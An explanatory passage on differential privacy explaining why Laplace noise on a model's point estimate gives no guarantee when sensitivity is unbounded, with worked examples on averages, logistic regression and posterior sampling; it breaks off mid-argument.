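# Why adding Laplace noise to a trained model's point estimate fails to give differential privacy when sensitivity is unbounded

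## What does differential privacy promise, and how does added noise deliver it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that publish results computed from personal data. It limits how much any one person's record can influence those results. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, under the name "ε-indistinguishability". It has since become a standard way of measuring privacy risk. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) identifies the tables of the 2020 US census as its most prominent use so far.

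The simplest way to meet the condition is to compute a result exactly and add random noise before publishing it. Applying this to a trained model means finding the parameter values that best fit the data, adding noise to them, and publishing the noisy values. Whether this protects anybody depends on how far a single record can move the best fit, and for many models there is no limit.

### The definition

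Picture a trusted curator, say a hospital, with a dataset x of n records, one per patient. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one record: swap one patient's record for any other possible record, leave the rest alone, and the result is a neighbour of x. The curator runs a *mechanism* M, a procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output that depends partly on chance. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

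$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

Since x and x′ can be swapped, the two probabilities lie within a factor of e^ε of each other. The curator chooses ε. A value of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.11, 0.5 allows about 1.65, and 5 allows about 148, which is a very weak constraint.

The *privacy loss* at an output t is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities (or densities, if the output is continuous) under the two datasets:

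$$L(t)=\ln\frac{\Pr[M(x)=t]}{\Pr[M(x')=t]}.$$

Under ε-differential privacy, this number stays between −ε and ε for every output. Suppose an attacker knows every patient's record but one and has narrowed the last to two possible values. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the odds between those values by the ratio above. At ε = 0.5, even odds can therefore rise to at most 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. By the same limit, a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect the true value at most 8.2% of the time.

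Differential privacy still allows people to learn about the population. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) give the example of Alice, a known smoker, in the journal version of the original paper. A differentially private study may show that smoking and lung disease are correlated, and a reader may conclude that Alice is at high risk. The reader would have reached the same conclusion with nearly the same probability if Alice had stayed out of the study.

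A looser version allows a small additive slack δ, which Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, stated as

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta.$$

This is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and "pure" differential privacy is the case δ = 0. The δ term allows for unlikely outputs with large privacy loss. If the loss stays within ε except with probability δ, the guarantee holds. Sarwate and colleagues point out that the converse fails, because a mechanism can satisfy the definition even when its loss exceeds ε with probability somewhat greater than δ. A mechanism that picks one of n patients at random and publishes the whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but it exposes somebody every time, so practitioners usually want δ far below 1/n.

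### Why every dataset counts

The inequality in the definition must hold for every pair of neighboring datasets that the mechanism accepts. Its probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random choices, never from assumptions about where the data came from. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) states that differential privacy is a property of the mechanism alone and does not depend on a prior distribution of the data. If even one pair breaks the inequality, the mechanism is therefore not ε-differentially private, even if that pair is contrived and the curator's actual dataset is well behaved.

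The guarantee has to cover the worst case because an average over typical cases can hide the harm in question, even though many estimates are stable on ordinary data. For the mechanism that publishes one random record, the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets differ by only 1/n in total variation distance, which is small when n is large. But the output "patient 17 has disease D" has probability 1/n under one dataset and zero under its neighbour, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. With a worst-case guarantee, the curator also doesn't have to guess what an attacker knows, because the inequality holds even against someone who knows both candidate datasets in full.

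### Using a private output, and publishing more than once

Anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output. For any function g, g(M(x)) is in a set S exactly when M(x) is in the set of outputs that g maps into S, and the privacy inequality already holds for that set. So if a model's parameters are private, all predictions made from them and any rounded copy of them are private too.

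Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. When the curator draws fresh noise for each release, the probability of a series of outputs is a product with one factor per release, so the losses sum. A release at ε₁ followed by one at ε₂ has a total privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the analyst chose the second question after seeing the first answer. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that share some patients and each publish at ε. A patient of both has a guarantee of only 2ε, although the hospitals never coordinated. If each of T releases satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, together they satisfy (Tε, Tδ)-differential privacy. Privacy also weakens as more records change. Each swapped record multiplies the factor by which an output's probability may change by e^ε, so k swaps allow a factor of e^{kε}.

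### Noise matched to sensitivity

Suppose the curator wants to publish f(x), which may be a single number or a list of numbers. The *global sensitivity* of f is the largest distance that its value can move between any two neighbouring datasets,

$$\Delta=\sup_{x,\,x'\ \text{neighbouring}}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_1,$$

where the double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences, coordinate by coordinate. For a count of patients with some condition, Δ = 1. For an average of n numbers that all lie between 0 and 1, it is 1/n. For a histogram it is 2, since a swap can take a patient out of one bin and put another patient into a different one. Δ depends on f and on which records are possible. It does not depend on the records that the hospital happens to hold.

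The *Laplace distribution* with scale b has density

$$h(y)=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|y|/b},$$

which looks like two exponential curves back to back, with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2·b. The *Laplace mechanism* publishes f(x) + Y, where Y is a draw from this distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. If f returns a list, each coordinate gets its own independent draw.

The proof that this is ε-differentially private is short. Fix two neighbouring datasets and any output t, and take f to be a single number. To produce t from x, the noise must equal t − f(x), and to produce it from x′ it must equal t − f(x′). The ratio of the two densities is therefore

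$$\frac{h(t-f(x))}{h(t-f(x'))}=\exp\!\left(\frac{|t-f(x')|-|t-f(x)|}{b}\right)\le \exp\!\left(\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{b}\right)\le e^{\Delta/b}=e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second is the definition of Δ. Integrating over all t in a set S gives the condition for S. For a list, the densities of the coordinates multiply, so their exponents add up to the distance used to define Δ, and the same argument applies. The argument also shows that noise of any scale b gives (Δ/b)-differential privacy. If the curator fixes b first, ε therefore grows in proportion to Δ.

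The mechanism is still in everyday use in this form. *Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) lists it among its standard tools.

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients publishes how many of them have diabetes, at ε = 0.5. The sensitivity is 1, so the Laplace noise has scale 1/0.5 = 2. Suppose also that the true count is 130 and that swapping one patient's record would make it 131. The densities of a few possible outputs under each count are as follows.

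| Published value | Density if the count is 130 | Density if the count is 131 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.092 | 0.056 | 1.65 |
| 130.5 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| 135 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.61 |

The ratio always stays between 0.61 and 1.65. Even an output as extreme as 200 gives 0.61, the same as 135, because in the tails the Laplace density falls by the same factor with every step outwards. The Gaussian density falls by a larger factor with each step, so the ratio grows without limit as the output moves away from the true value. Gaussian noise therefore gives only the version of differential privacy with δ above zero.

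The loss of accuracy is modest. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 patients, and the chance of an error larger than 6 patients is e⁻³, or about 5%. These figures would be the same for a dataset of a million patients, so the relative error shrinks as the dataset grows.

The two definitions of neighbouring datasets have confusing names. NIST, the US standards agency, uses *bounded differential privacy* for the definition in which neighbours differ by a change to one person's data, so both datasets have the same size. This change is the swap used here. NIST uses *unbounded differential privacy* for the definition in which neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one person's data. A swap is one removal and one addition, so a mechanism that is ε-differentially private for add-or-remove neighbours is 2ε-differentially private for swaps.

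Whether differential privacy is "bounded" or "unbounded" is separate from whether *sensitivity* is bounded. For example, a count has sensitivity 1 under "unbounded" differential privacy. An average of incomes with no upper limit has unbounded sensitivity even under "bounded" differential privacy, because replacing one person with a much richer one can change the average by an arbitrarily large amount.

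### The estimate that gets the noise

For each value of its parameters θ, a statistical model assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed dataset, treated as a function of θ. The *prior* is a distribution over θ that the analyst chooses before looking at the data. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after seeing the data. A *point estimate* is a single value of θ reported as the fit. The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the point estimate at which the posterior is highest.

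Suppose ten patients take a drug and seven recover, and let θ be the probability that a patient recovers. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³, which peaks at 0.7. An analyst who finds extreme values of θ implausible might choose a prior proportional to θ(1−θ). The posterior is then proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)⁴, and its peak, the MAP estimate, is 8/12, or about 0.667. In general, with s recoveries among n patients, the MAP estimate under this prior is (s+1)/(n+2).

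A good deal of ordinary model fitting is MAP estimation under another name. Suppose a linear model predicts each y from a vector of inputs z as θ·z, and the errors are independent and Gaussian with variance σ². The log-likelihood is then, up to a constant, minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². Maximising it means minimising the squared errors, so least squares is the MAP estimate under a flat prior. A Gaussian prior on θ with mean zero and variance τ² in each coordinate adds a penalty on large parameters, and the MAP estimate minimises

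$$\sum_{i}(y_i-\theta\cdot z_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared parameters. Statisticians know this as ridge regression. The usual loss for training a classifier, cross-entropy, is likewise a negative log-likelihood, and a squared penalty on the weights again plays the part of a Gaussian prior. A training run that reaches the minimum of such a loss has found a MAP estimate, although in a large neural network the optimiser may well stop somewhere else.

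Publishing such an estimate unaltered does not protect the patients' privacy. If the hospital announces 0.667, someone who knows that six of nine patients recovered can work out that the tenth did too, because otherwise the figure would have been 7/12, or 0.583.

Any rule that involves no chance fails in the same way, unless it ignores the data. If the rule gives different answers on two datasets of the same size, we can turn one dataset into the other by swapping one record at a time, and at least one swap must change the answer. The answer before that swap has probability 1 on one of the two neighbouring datasets and 0 on the other, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. No ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, and every rule meets the definition when δ is 1.

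Laplace noise fixes this in the drug trial. One swap changes s by at most 1, so the MAP estimate has global sensitivity 1/(n+2). At ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 1/6 for ten patients, which is too large for the estimate to be useful, but only about 0.002 for a thousand. If the noisy value falls below 0 or above 1, the hospital can move it to the nearest end of the range without weakening the privacy guarantee, because that step uses only the noisy value. The sensitivity is bounded because each patient counts as 0 or 1 and the denominator is fixed. The least squares estimate instead divides by a quantity that depends on the records and can come arbitrarily close to zero, so neither its sensitivity Δ nor the noise scale Δ/ε has a finite value.

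## Why does noise of a fixed size fail when one record can move the estimate without limit?

If Δ is not finite, adding Laplace noise cannot give even a weak privacy guarantee, however large the noise scale b. A short calculation shows this, and a slightly longer argument extends the result to every other kind of noise that doesn't depend on the data.

### The exact loss under Laplace noise

The proof for the Laplace mechanism bounded the privacy loss between two neighbouring datasets x and x′ by the distance between f(x) and f(x′), divided by b. Some outputs reach that bound. Take t = f(x), which requires no noise at all under x but noise of f(x) − f(x′) under x′. The loss there is

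$$\ln\frac{h(0)}{h(f(x)-f(x'))}=\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{b}.$$

The largest privacy loss between two datasets therefore equals the distance between their estimates divided by b. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) use this comparison in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* to prove that Laplace noise gives ε-differential privacy if and only if b is at least Δ/ε.

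The worst loss occurs half the time, because every output on the side of f(x) away from f(x′) has that loss, and the noise is equally likely to fall on either side.

A curator who aims for ε = 0.5 but underestimates a finite sensitivity Δ by a factor of ten gets ε = 5. Casacuberta and colleagues found errors of this kind in essentially all the differential privacy libraries of the time, because rounding and overflow in computer arithmetic let one record move a sum further than it would in exact arithmetic. When sensitivity is unbounded, no finite ε holds. For any noise scale b and any finite ε, replacing some record moves the estimate by more than bε, which violates the privacy inequality.

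Allowing a slack δ doesn't help. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calculated the smallest δ for which Laplace noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private:

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-e^{(\varepsilon-\Delta/b)/2}\right).$$

At ε = 1, if swapping one record moves the estimate by 2b, the smallest δ that works is 0.39. It rises to 0.86 for a move of 5b and 0.989 for a move of 10b. As the distance grows, the required δ approaches 1, where every procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

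### The same result for any noise that ignores the data

Noise that produces huge values more often than Laplace noise would also fail if it doesn't depend on the data. Swapping a record then shifts the distribution of outputs without changing its shape, so the guarantee depends entirely on how much the noise distribution overlaps with shifted copies of itself. *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* (2021) gives an exact test for whole-number noise, under which the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every copy shifted by up to the sensitivity stays close enough to the original. *Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the version for δ = 0. When sensitivity is unbounded, the shifts have no upper limit, and any distribution shifted far enough hardly overlaps with the original.

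To prove this, let Z be noise with any distribution, and let M(x) = f(x) + Z. For any small η > 0, some interval from −r to r contains Z with probability at least 1 − η, because the total probability is 1. Since the sensitivity is unbounded, there are neighbouring datasets x and x′ whose estimates f(x) and f(x′) are more than 2r apart. Let S be the interval from f(x) − r to f(x) + r.

Under x, the output lands in S whenever the noise lies between −r and r, which has probability at least 1 − η. Under x′, the output can reach S only if the noise carries it more than r away from f(x′), which has probability at most η. Differential privacy then requires

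$$1-\eta\;\le\;\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\eta+\delta,$$

so δ must be at least 1 − (1 + e^ε)η. This holds for every η, however small, while ε stays fixed, and so δ = 1. Even at the very weak ε = 5, an η of one in a million already forces δ above 0.9998.

The same proof works for a list of parameters, with a ball of radius r in place of the interval. The curator may choose the noise based on f, n and ε. The proof requires only that the noise distribution be the same whichever records the dataset holds, so it does not cover noise fitted to the data.

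Suppose an observer knows both candidate datasets and wants to tell which one the curator holds. The datasets give estimates of 0 and 10, and the curator adds Laplace noise with scale 1. The observer guesses the dataset whose estimate is nearer to the published value. This guess is wrong only if the noise moves the value more than 5 toward the other estimate, which has probability ½e⁻⁵, or about 0.3%, whichever dataset is the true one.

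Sarwate and colleagues express differential privacy as a limit on these error rates. The false alarm rate plus e^ε times the missed detection rate must be at least 1 − δ, and the same must hold with the two rates swapped. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, an observer whose two error rates are equal must be wrong at least 27% of the time. An error rate of 0.3% requires an ε of at least 5.7, or a δ of at least 0.987 if ε is 1. These figures come from a single crude guessing rule, so they are lower than the exact values, which are 10 and 0.989.

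The next table lists the midpoint rule's error rate for three kinds of noise. The Cauchy distribution, whose density at scale 1 is proportional to 1/(1 + y²), has tails so heavy that it has no mean.

| Distance between the estimates, in noise scales | Laplace | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 0.00003% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.064% |

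Gaussian noise has the largest privacy loss at large distances because its tails are the thinnest. The worst loss for Cauchy noise grows much more slowly, roughly as twice the logarithm of the distance. It is 4.6 at a distance of 10 and about 32 at a distance of ten million, where Laplace noise of the same scale has a loss of ten million. But the logarithm still grows without limit, so no finite ε covers all distances. *Heavy-Tailed Privacy* (2025) builds a mechanism from the alpha-stable distributions, which include the Cauchy, but it too assumes that queries have finite sensitivity.

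### An average of unbounded values

Suppose a bank publishes the average of 100 account balances and sets no upper limit on a balance. Changing one balance from zero to a billion moves the average by ten million. If the bank adds Laplace noise of scale 1,000, the worst-case privacy loss for this change is 10,000, so the output densities before and after the change can differ by a factor of e^10,000. Raising the scale to ten million reduces that loss to 1, but changing the balance from zero to a trillion moves the average by ten billion and gives a loss of 1,000. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) states that the Laplace mechanism can release an average with a differential privacy guarantee only if the possible data values are bounded.

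This average is also a point estimate, the MAP estimate of the mean of a Gaussian with known variance under a flat prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero only multiplies the average by a positive constant below 1, so one record can still move the estimate without limit.

Switching to the median, which is known for resisting outliers, does not help either. If 51 of 101 balances are zero and 50 are a billion, the median is zero, but changing one zero to a billion makes the median a billion. For this reason, *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators* (2019) warns that the Laplace mechanism does not apply directly to the mean or the median of unbounded data.

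Sarwate and colleagues conclude that no mechanism for estimating the average, whether or not it adds noise, can keep its expected squared error below a fixed limit σ² on every dataset and also be (ε, δ)-differentially private, for any finite ε and any δ below 1. This follows from the interval argument. If the expected squared error is at most σ², then by Chebyshev's inequality the output is within 10σ of the true average at least 99% of the time. Two neighbouring datasets whose averages are more than 20σ apart then give the inequality above with η = 0.01, and wider intervals make η as small as desired.

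### An unbounded estimate from bounded data

An estimate can be unbounded even when every record is bounded, as in logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. In its simplest form, logistic regression has a single parameter θ and gives a record with input x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) of having the label 1.

Suppose 100 records all have x = 1, with 99 labelled 1 and the last labelled 0. Write p for 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The log-likelihood is

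$$99\ln p+\ln(1-p),$$

which peaks at p = 0.99. The corresponding θ is ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99, or about 4.6. Now swap the last record's label from 0 to 1. The log-likelihood becomes 100 ln p, which rises with every increase in θ and never reaches a peak. No finite θ fits best, and the estimate is infinite. The arithmetic is that of any log-odds computed from counts: *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* notes that the usual formula has no defined value once one of the counts is zero.

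Statisticians call this situation *separation*. With several inputs, it arises when some weighted sum of them is positive for every record labelled 1 and negative for every record labelled 0. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* explains that scaling up those weights then drives the loss towards zero, so no finite weights minimise it. According to *Integration of model-based recursive partitioning with bias reduction estimation*, Albert and Anderson showed that the maximum likelihood estimate has an infinite component if and only if the data are separated, provided the definition of separation also allows weighted sums of exactly zero.

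In practice a program has to return some number, and *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* points out that on separated data this number can vary considerably between programs because their stopping criteria differ. In the example, a program that stops once the slope of the average loss falls below 10⁻⁸ would report a θ of about 18.4. With Laplace noise of scale 1, the swap then has a privacy loss of 13.8, and a stricter stopping criterion increases the privacy loss. A curator could derive a finite sensitivity from the stopping rule, but not from the model alone.

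The difficulty also doesn't depend on an estimate that is literally infinite. Leave the last label at 0 and change that record's input from 1 to a small positive number c. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\frac{99}{1+e^{\theta}}=\frac{c}{1+e^{-c\theta}}.$$

For small c, the right-hand side is close to c/2, so θ is close to ln(198/c), which is about 19.1 when c is one millionth and 32.9 when c is one trillionth. Although every input lies between 0 and 1, every label is 0 or 1, and every estimate is finite, swapping one record can move the estimate from 4.6 to an arbitrarily large value.

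Meanwhile the model's predictions hardly change. In the version with the swapped label, the fitted probability at x = 1 goes from 0.99 to 1. Publishing this probability instead of θ would give a sensitivity of only 1/100, because the probability is the share of records labelled 1. The parameter diverges because all large values of θ fit the data almost equally well, so the posterior under a flat prior is nearly flat there. A prior that penalises large values would keep the estimate finite, but the size of the noise would then depend on the strength of the penalty.

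### The objection that such datasets are rare

A practitioner might argue that no customer will ever have a balance of a trillion, and that a guarantee failing only on unrealistic datasets is good enough.

In the logistic example, the two datasets that no fixed noise can protect are also the two most likely ones. If each label is 1 with probability 0.99, the chance that 100 records contain exactly 99 such labels is 37%, and the chance that they contain 100 is also 37%. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* adds that separation becomes more probable as samples get smaller, which is also when a single record most needs protection.

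The objection is stronger for the average, and Rubinstein and Aldà (2017) worked out how far it holds in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*. They consider a bank that publishes the average time until its customers default on their loans. The times have no upper limit, so no noise scale gives ε-differential privacy. But suppose the times are independent draws from an exponential distribution with average m. If the bank adds Laplace noise as though the sensitivity were m·ln(1/γ)/n, the privacy inequality holds for all but a share γ of randomly drawn neighbouring pairs.

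With 1,000 customers, an average of five years and γ = 1%, this stand-in for the sensitivity is 0.023 years. At ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of about 17 days, which is small compared with an average of five years.

The bank gives up protection for the customers with the most unusual records, because the exempted 1% of pairs are those in which the old and new default times differ by more than 23 years. These customers often have the most to fear from an attack. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) describes attacks as more successful in practice against outliers than against typical records. The 1% figure also depends on the assumed distribution. If the true average default time is ten years instead of five, the exempted share rises to 10%.

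*Random Differential Privacy* (2011) introduced this weaker promise, but its conclusion explicitly does not recommend abandoning differential privacy for it. Differential privacy must hold for every neighbouring pair, so a mechanism that fails only on improbable datasets still fails to provide it. *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) defends using probability ratios on the ground that they protect rare cases, whereas *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) notes that a cap on the average information leaked still allows "rare but arbitrarily large disclosures".

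Relying on a known distribution is also somewhat circular. Sarwate and colleagues remark that if the designer of a mechanism already knows the distribution of hair loss among cancer patients, nobody needs to collect data from patients to find the average. They instead assume only that the values lie within known bounds, with any distribution inside them.

### Large but finite sensitivity

Such bounds remove the impossibility, however wide they are. If the bank limits each balance to between zero and a billion, the average of 100 balances has a sensitivity of ten million. Adding Laplace noise of scale twenty million then gives every customer the privacy guarantee at ε = 0.5. But if the true average is 50,000, the published figure is useless, because the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 million.

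*Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* uses the example of Elon Musk, the wealthiest person in the world in 2023. Average wealth changes significantly depending on whether the data include Musk, so a mechanism that protects him at a given level of privacy loss must give a much less accurate answer. A curator can still trade accuracy against privacy by choosing a different ε. But when sensitivity is unbounded, noise of a fixed size gives no differential privacy guarantee at any ε.

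The curator must enforce the bound, not just assume it. NIST's *Summation and Average Queries* gives the example of pumpkin spice latte prices, where some café may charge more than any limit an analyst assumes. NIST therefore recommends clipping, which replaces any value above a chosen limit with the limit. Setting the limit too high adds a lot of unnecessary noise, and setting it too low distorts too many values. If the bank clips balances at 500,000, the sensitivity of the average falls to 5,000 and the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.5 falls to about 14,000, which is still large compared with an average of 50,000.

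More data can also make an average with a large finite sensitivity usable. With a million accounts and the original limit of a billion, the sensitivity is 1,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2,800. Without any limit, a million accounts help no more than a hundred do, because a single balance can still be so large that a millionth of it exceeds any change the bank scaled the noise to hide.

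## Why can a random draw from the posterior be private when its peak is not?

Adding noise to an estimate hides a swap only if the noise is large compared with the distance that the estimate moves. There is another way to bring chance into the output, called *posterior sampling*. The curator computes the posterior and publishes one random draw from it. The posterior is then itself the distribution of outputs, so the privacy loss at a parameter value θ is

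$$\ln\frac{\pi(\theta\mid x)}{\pi(\theta\mid x')},$$

where π(θ | x) is the posterior density at θ given the dataset x. This depends on how much the swap changes the density at each θ. How far the peak moves doesn't enter into it, and a nearly flat posterior can have a peak that moves a long way while its density hardly changes anywhere.

In the drug trial, seven of ten patients recovered and the posterior was proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)⁴. Suppose the hospital rules out recovery probabilities below 0.1 and above 0.9, so the posterior is zero there. If one of the seven had not recovered, the posterior would be proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)⁵ on the same range.

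| Published θ | Density if seven recovered | Density if six recovered | Ratio | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.0006 | 0.07 | −2.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| 0.667 | 3.12 | 2.48 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 5.66 | 1.73 |

The ratio rises steadily with θ, so for this pair of datasets every draw has a loss between −2.66 and 1.73. If the hospital published the exact peak instead, the loss would be infinite, because the two posteriors peak at different values.

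### A bound for every pair of datasets

Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved an upper bound on the privacy loss that holds for all neighbouring datasets and any prior. They assume that the log-likelihood of a single record, ln p(xᵢ | θ), lies between −B and B for every possible record and every θ the model allows.

Written out with its normalising constant Z(x), the posterior density is

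$$\pi(\theta\mid x)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\theta)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\int \pi(\theta)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Let x′ be the dataset in which x′ₖ has replaced record xₖ. In the ratio of the two posterior densities, the prior and the likelihoods of the other n − 1 records cancel, which leaves two factors:

$$\frac{\pi(\theta\mid x)}{\pi(\theta\mid x')}=\frac{p(x_k\mid\theta)}{p(x'_k\mid\theta)}\times\frac{Z(x')}{Z(x)}.$$

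The first factor is a likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is the difference between two log-likelihoods, each between −B and B, so the factor is at most e^{2B}.

The second factor is the ratio of the integral for x′ to the integral for x. At each θ, the integrands differ only in the likelihood of the swapped record, so the one for x′ is at most e^{2B} times the one for x. The same bound holds for the integrals, so the second factor is also at most e^{2B}. The product of the two factors is at most e^{4B}, which means one posterior draw is 4B-differentially private.

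The proof doesn't use any distance between parameter values, so it also works when θ is a function or a model chosen from a list. It works for any number of records.

However, the constant is often larger than necessary. In the drug trial, the log-likelihood of one patient's outcome is ln θ or ln(1−θ), which lies between −2.30 and −0.11, so B = 2.30 and ε = 9.2. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2013) limits the difference between log-likelihoods instead. If no swap changes the log-likelihood by more than C at any θ, each factor is at most e^C and a draw is 2C-differentially private. For the drug trial, C = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, which improves the guarantee to ε = 4.39.

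Pure differential privacy requires some limit of this kind. The logarithm of the first factor is the *log-likelihood ratio*, r(θ), and the second factor is the same for every θ, so the privacy loss is r(θ) plus a constant. Since both posterior densities integrate to 1, neither can be higher than the other everywhere, so the loss cannot be always positive or always negative. If R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of r, the largest absolute loss therefore lies between R/2 and R. For the two datasets in the table, R is 4.39 and the largest absolute loss is 2.66. In a model where R can be arbitrarily large, no finite ε bounds the privacy loss for all posterior draws.

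These guarantees apply to a single draw, and releasing N independent draws multiplies the privacy loss by N. Publishing the posterior mean or the full posterior curve involves no randomness, so it gives no protection.

### The exponential mechanism

Wang and colleagues note that posterior sampling is an instance of the *exponential mechanism*, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 as a general way of choosing an output privately. The curator gives each possible output θ a score u(x, θ) that measures how good it would be for the dataset x, then draws θ with probability proportional to

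$$\pi(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(x,\theta)}{2\Delta_u}\right).$$

Here π is a weighting fixed in advance, and Δᵤ is the largest change that one swap can make to the score of any output. The proof of ε-differential privacy bounds the same two factors as before. A swap changes the exponential by a factor of at most e^{ε/2} and the normalising constant by at most another e^{ε/2}. If the score is the log-likelihood of the whole dataset and the weighting is the prior, then Δᵤ is at most 2B. At ε = 4B the formula gives the ordinary posterior.

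Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the exponential mechanism as a generalisation of the Laplace mechanism. To see the connection, let the score be minus the distance between θ and the estimate f(x), with a flat weighting. One swap changes this score by at most Δ, the global sensitivity of f, and the draw is f(x) plus Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε. (Half that scale is enough in this case, because the normalising constant is the same for every dataset.)

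The Laplace mechanism scores a parameter value θ by how close it is to the best fit, while posterior sampling scores it by how well it fits the data. If one record can move the best fit arbitrarily far, it can change the Laplace score by an arbitrarily large amount, even though it may only slightly change how well any given θ fits.

### Sharpening the posterior until only the peak is left

A curator who wants a smaller ε can multiply the log-likelihood by a number β below 1 before drawing, a step called *tempering*. In the proof, each factor is then at most e^{2βB}, so the draw is 4βB-differentially private. To reach a chosen ε, Wang and colleagues set β = min(1, ε/(4B)).

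Raising β has the opposite effect. For any two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, the ratio of their tempered densities is

$$\frac{\pi(\theta_1)}{\pi(\theta_2)}\exp\!\big(\beta\,[\ell(\theta_1)-\ell(\theta_2)]\big),$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the whole dataset. If θ₁ fits better than θ₂, this ratio grows without limit as β does. When there is a single best fit, nearly all the probability therefore gathers around it, and the draw tends to the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the MAP estimate under a flat prior. Wang and colleagues also raise the prior to the power β. The draw then tends to the MAP estimate under the original prior. Since the prior cancels from the density ratio, the privacy guarantee is the same in both versions.

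The table shows the effect in the drug trial when β applies to both the likelihood and the prior. The guarantee is 4.39β.

| β | Guaranteed ε | Standard deviation of the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 44 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 439 | 0.01 |

As β grows, the draw concentrates around the peak at 0.667 and the privacy guarantee weakens. Publishing the peak itself corresponds to an infinite β and an infinite ε, so it has no privacy guarantee.

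Tempering makes the draw less accurate. Wang and colleagues show that for large datasets, under standard regularity conditions, the draw's variance around the true parameter is 1 + 4B/ε times that of the best non-private estimator. An untempered draw has ε = 4B, so its variance is twice that of the best non-private estimator.

Posterior sampling isn't always better than adding Laplace noise. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients recover and the hospital wants ε = 0.44. A draw from the tempered posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The MAP estimate has a sensitivity of only 1/1,002, so it needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Posterior sampling is more useful when the sensitivity of the estimate is large or unbounded but that of the log-likelihood ratio is not.

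### Replacing the bound with a limit on slopes

Many common models have no finite B or C. If the hospital allowed every recovery probability between 0 and 1, the log-likelihood of a recovery would fall to minus infinity as θ approached 0. Dimitrakakis and colleagues suggest excluding such extreme values from the prior, as the hospital did. The curator can do this by drawing from the full posterior until a value falls in the allowed range, and publishing only that value.

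They also study a weaker condition, under which extreme parameter values remain possible but the prior gives them exponentially little probability. The resulting guarantee has ε = 0 and a slack of

$$\delta=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}K\,(1+2L_0+1/c)}$$

for datasets that differ in one record. Here L₀ and c describe how quickly the prior probability falls off, and K is the largest possible ratio of the maximum likelihood to the average likelihood under the prior. Since K is at least 1, this δ is always above 0.7, which is far too large to protect anybody. In their example of yes-or-no data with a beta prior, L₀ is the logarithm of the number of records, and δ exceeds 1 with as few as two records.

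A condition on slopes works much better. In logistic regression with one parameter, changing the label of a record with input z changes its log-likelihood by θz. This has no upper limit if θ has none, but its slope, as θ varies, is only z. In 2016, Minami, Arai and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy without Sensitivity*, used this to obtain (ε, δ)-differential privacy for models with an unbounded log-likelihood ratio. They make two assumptions:

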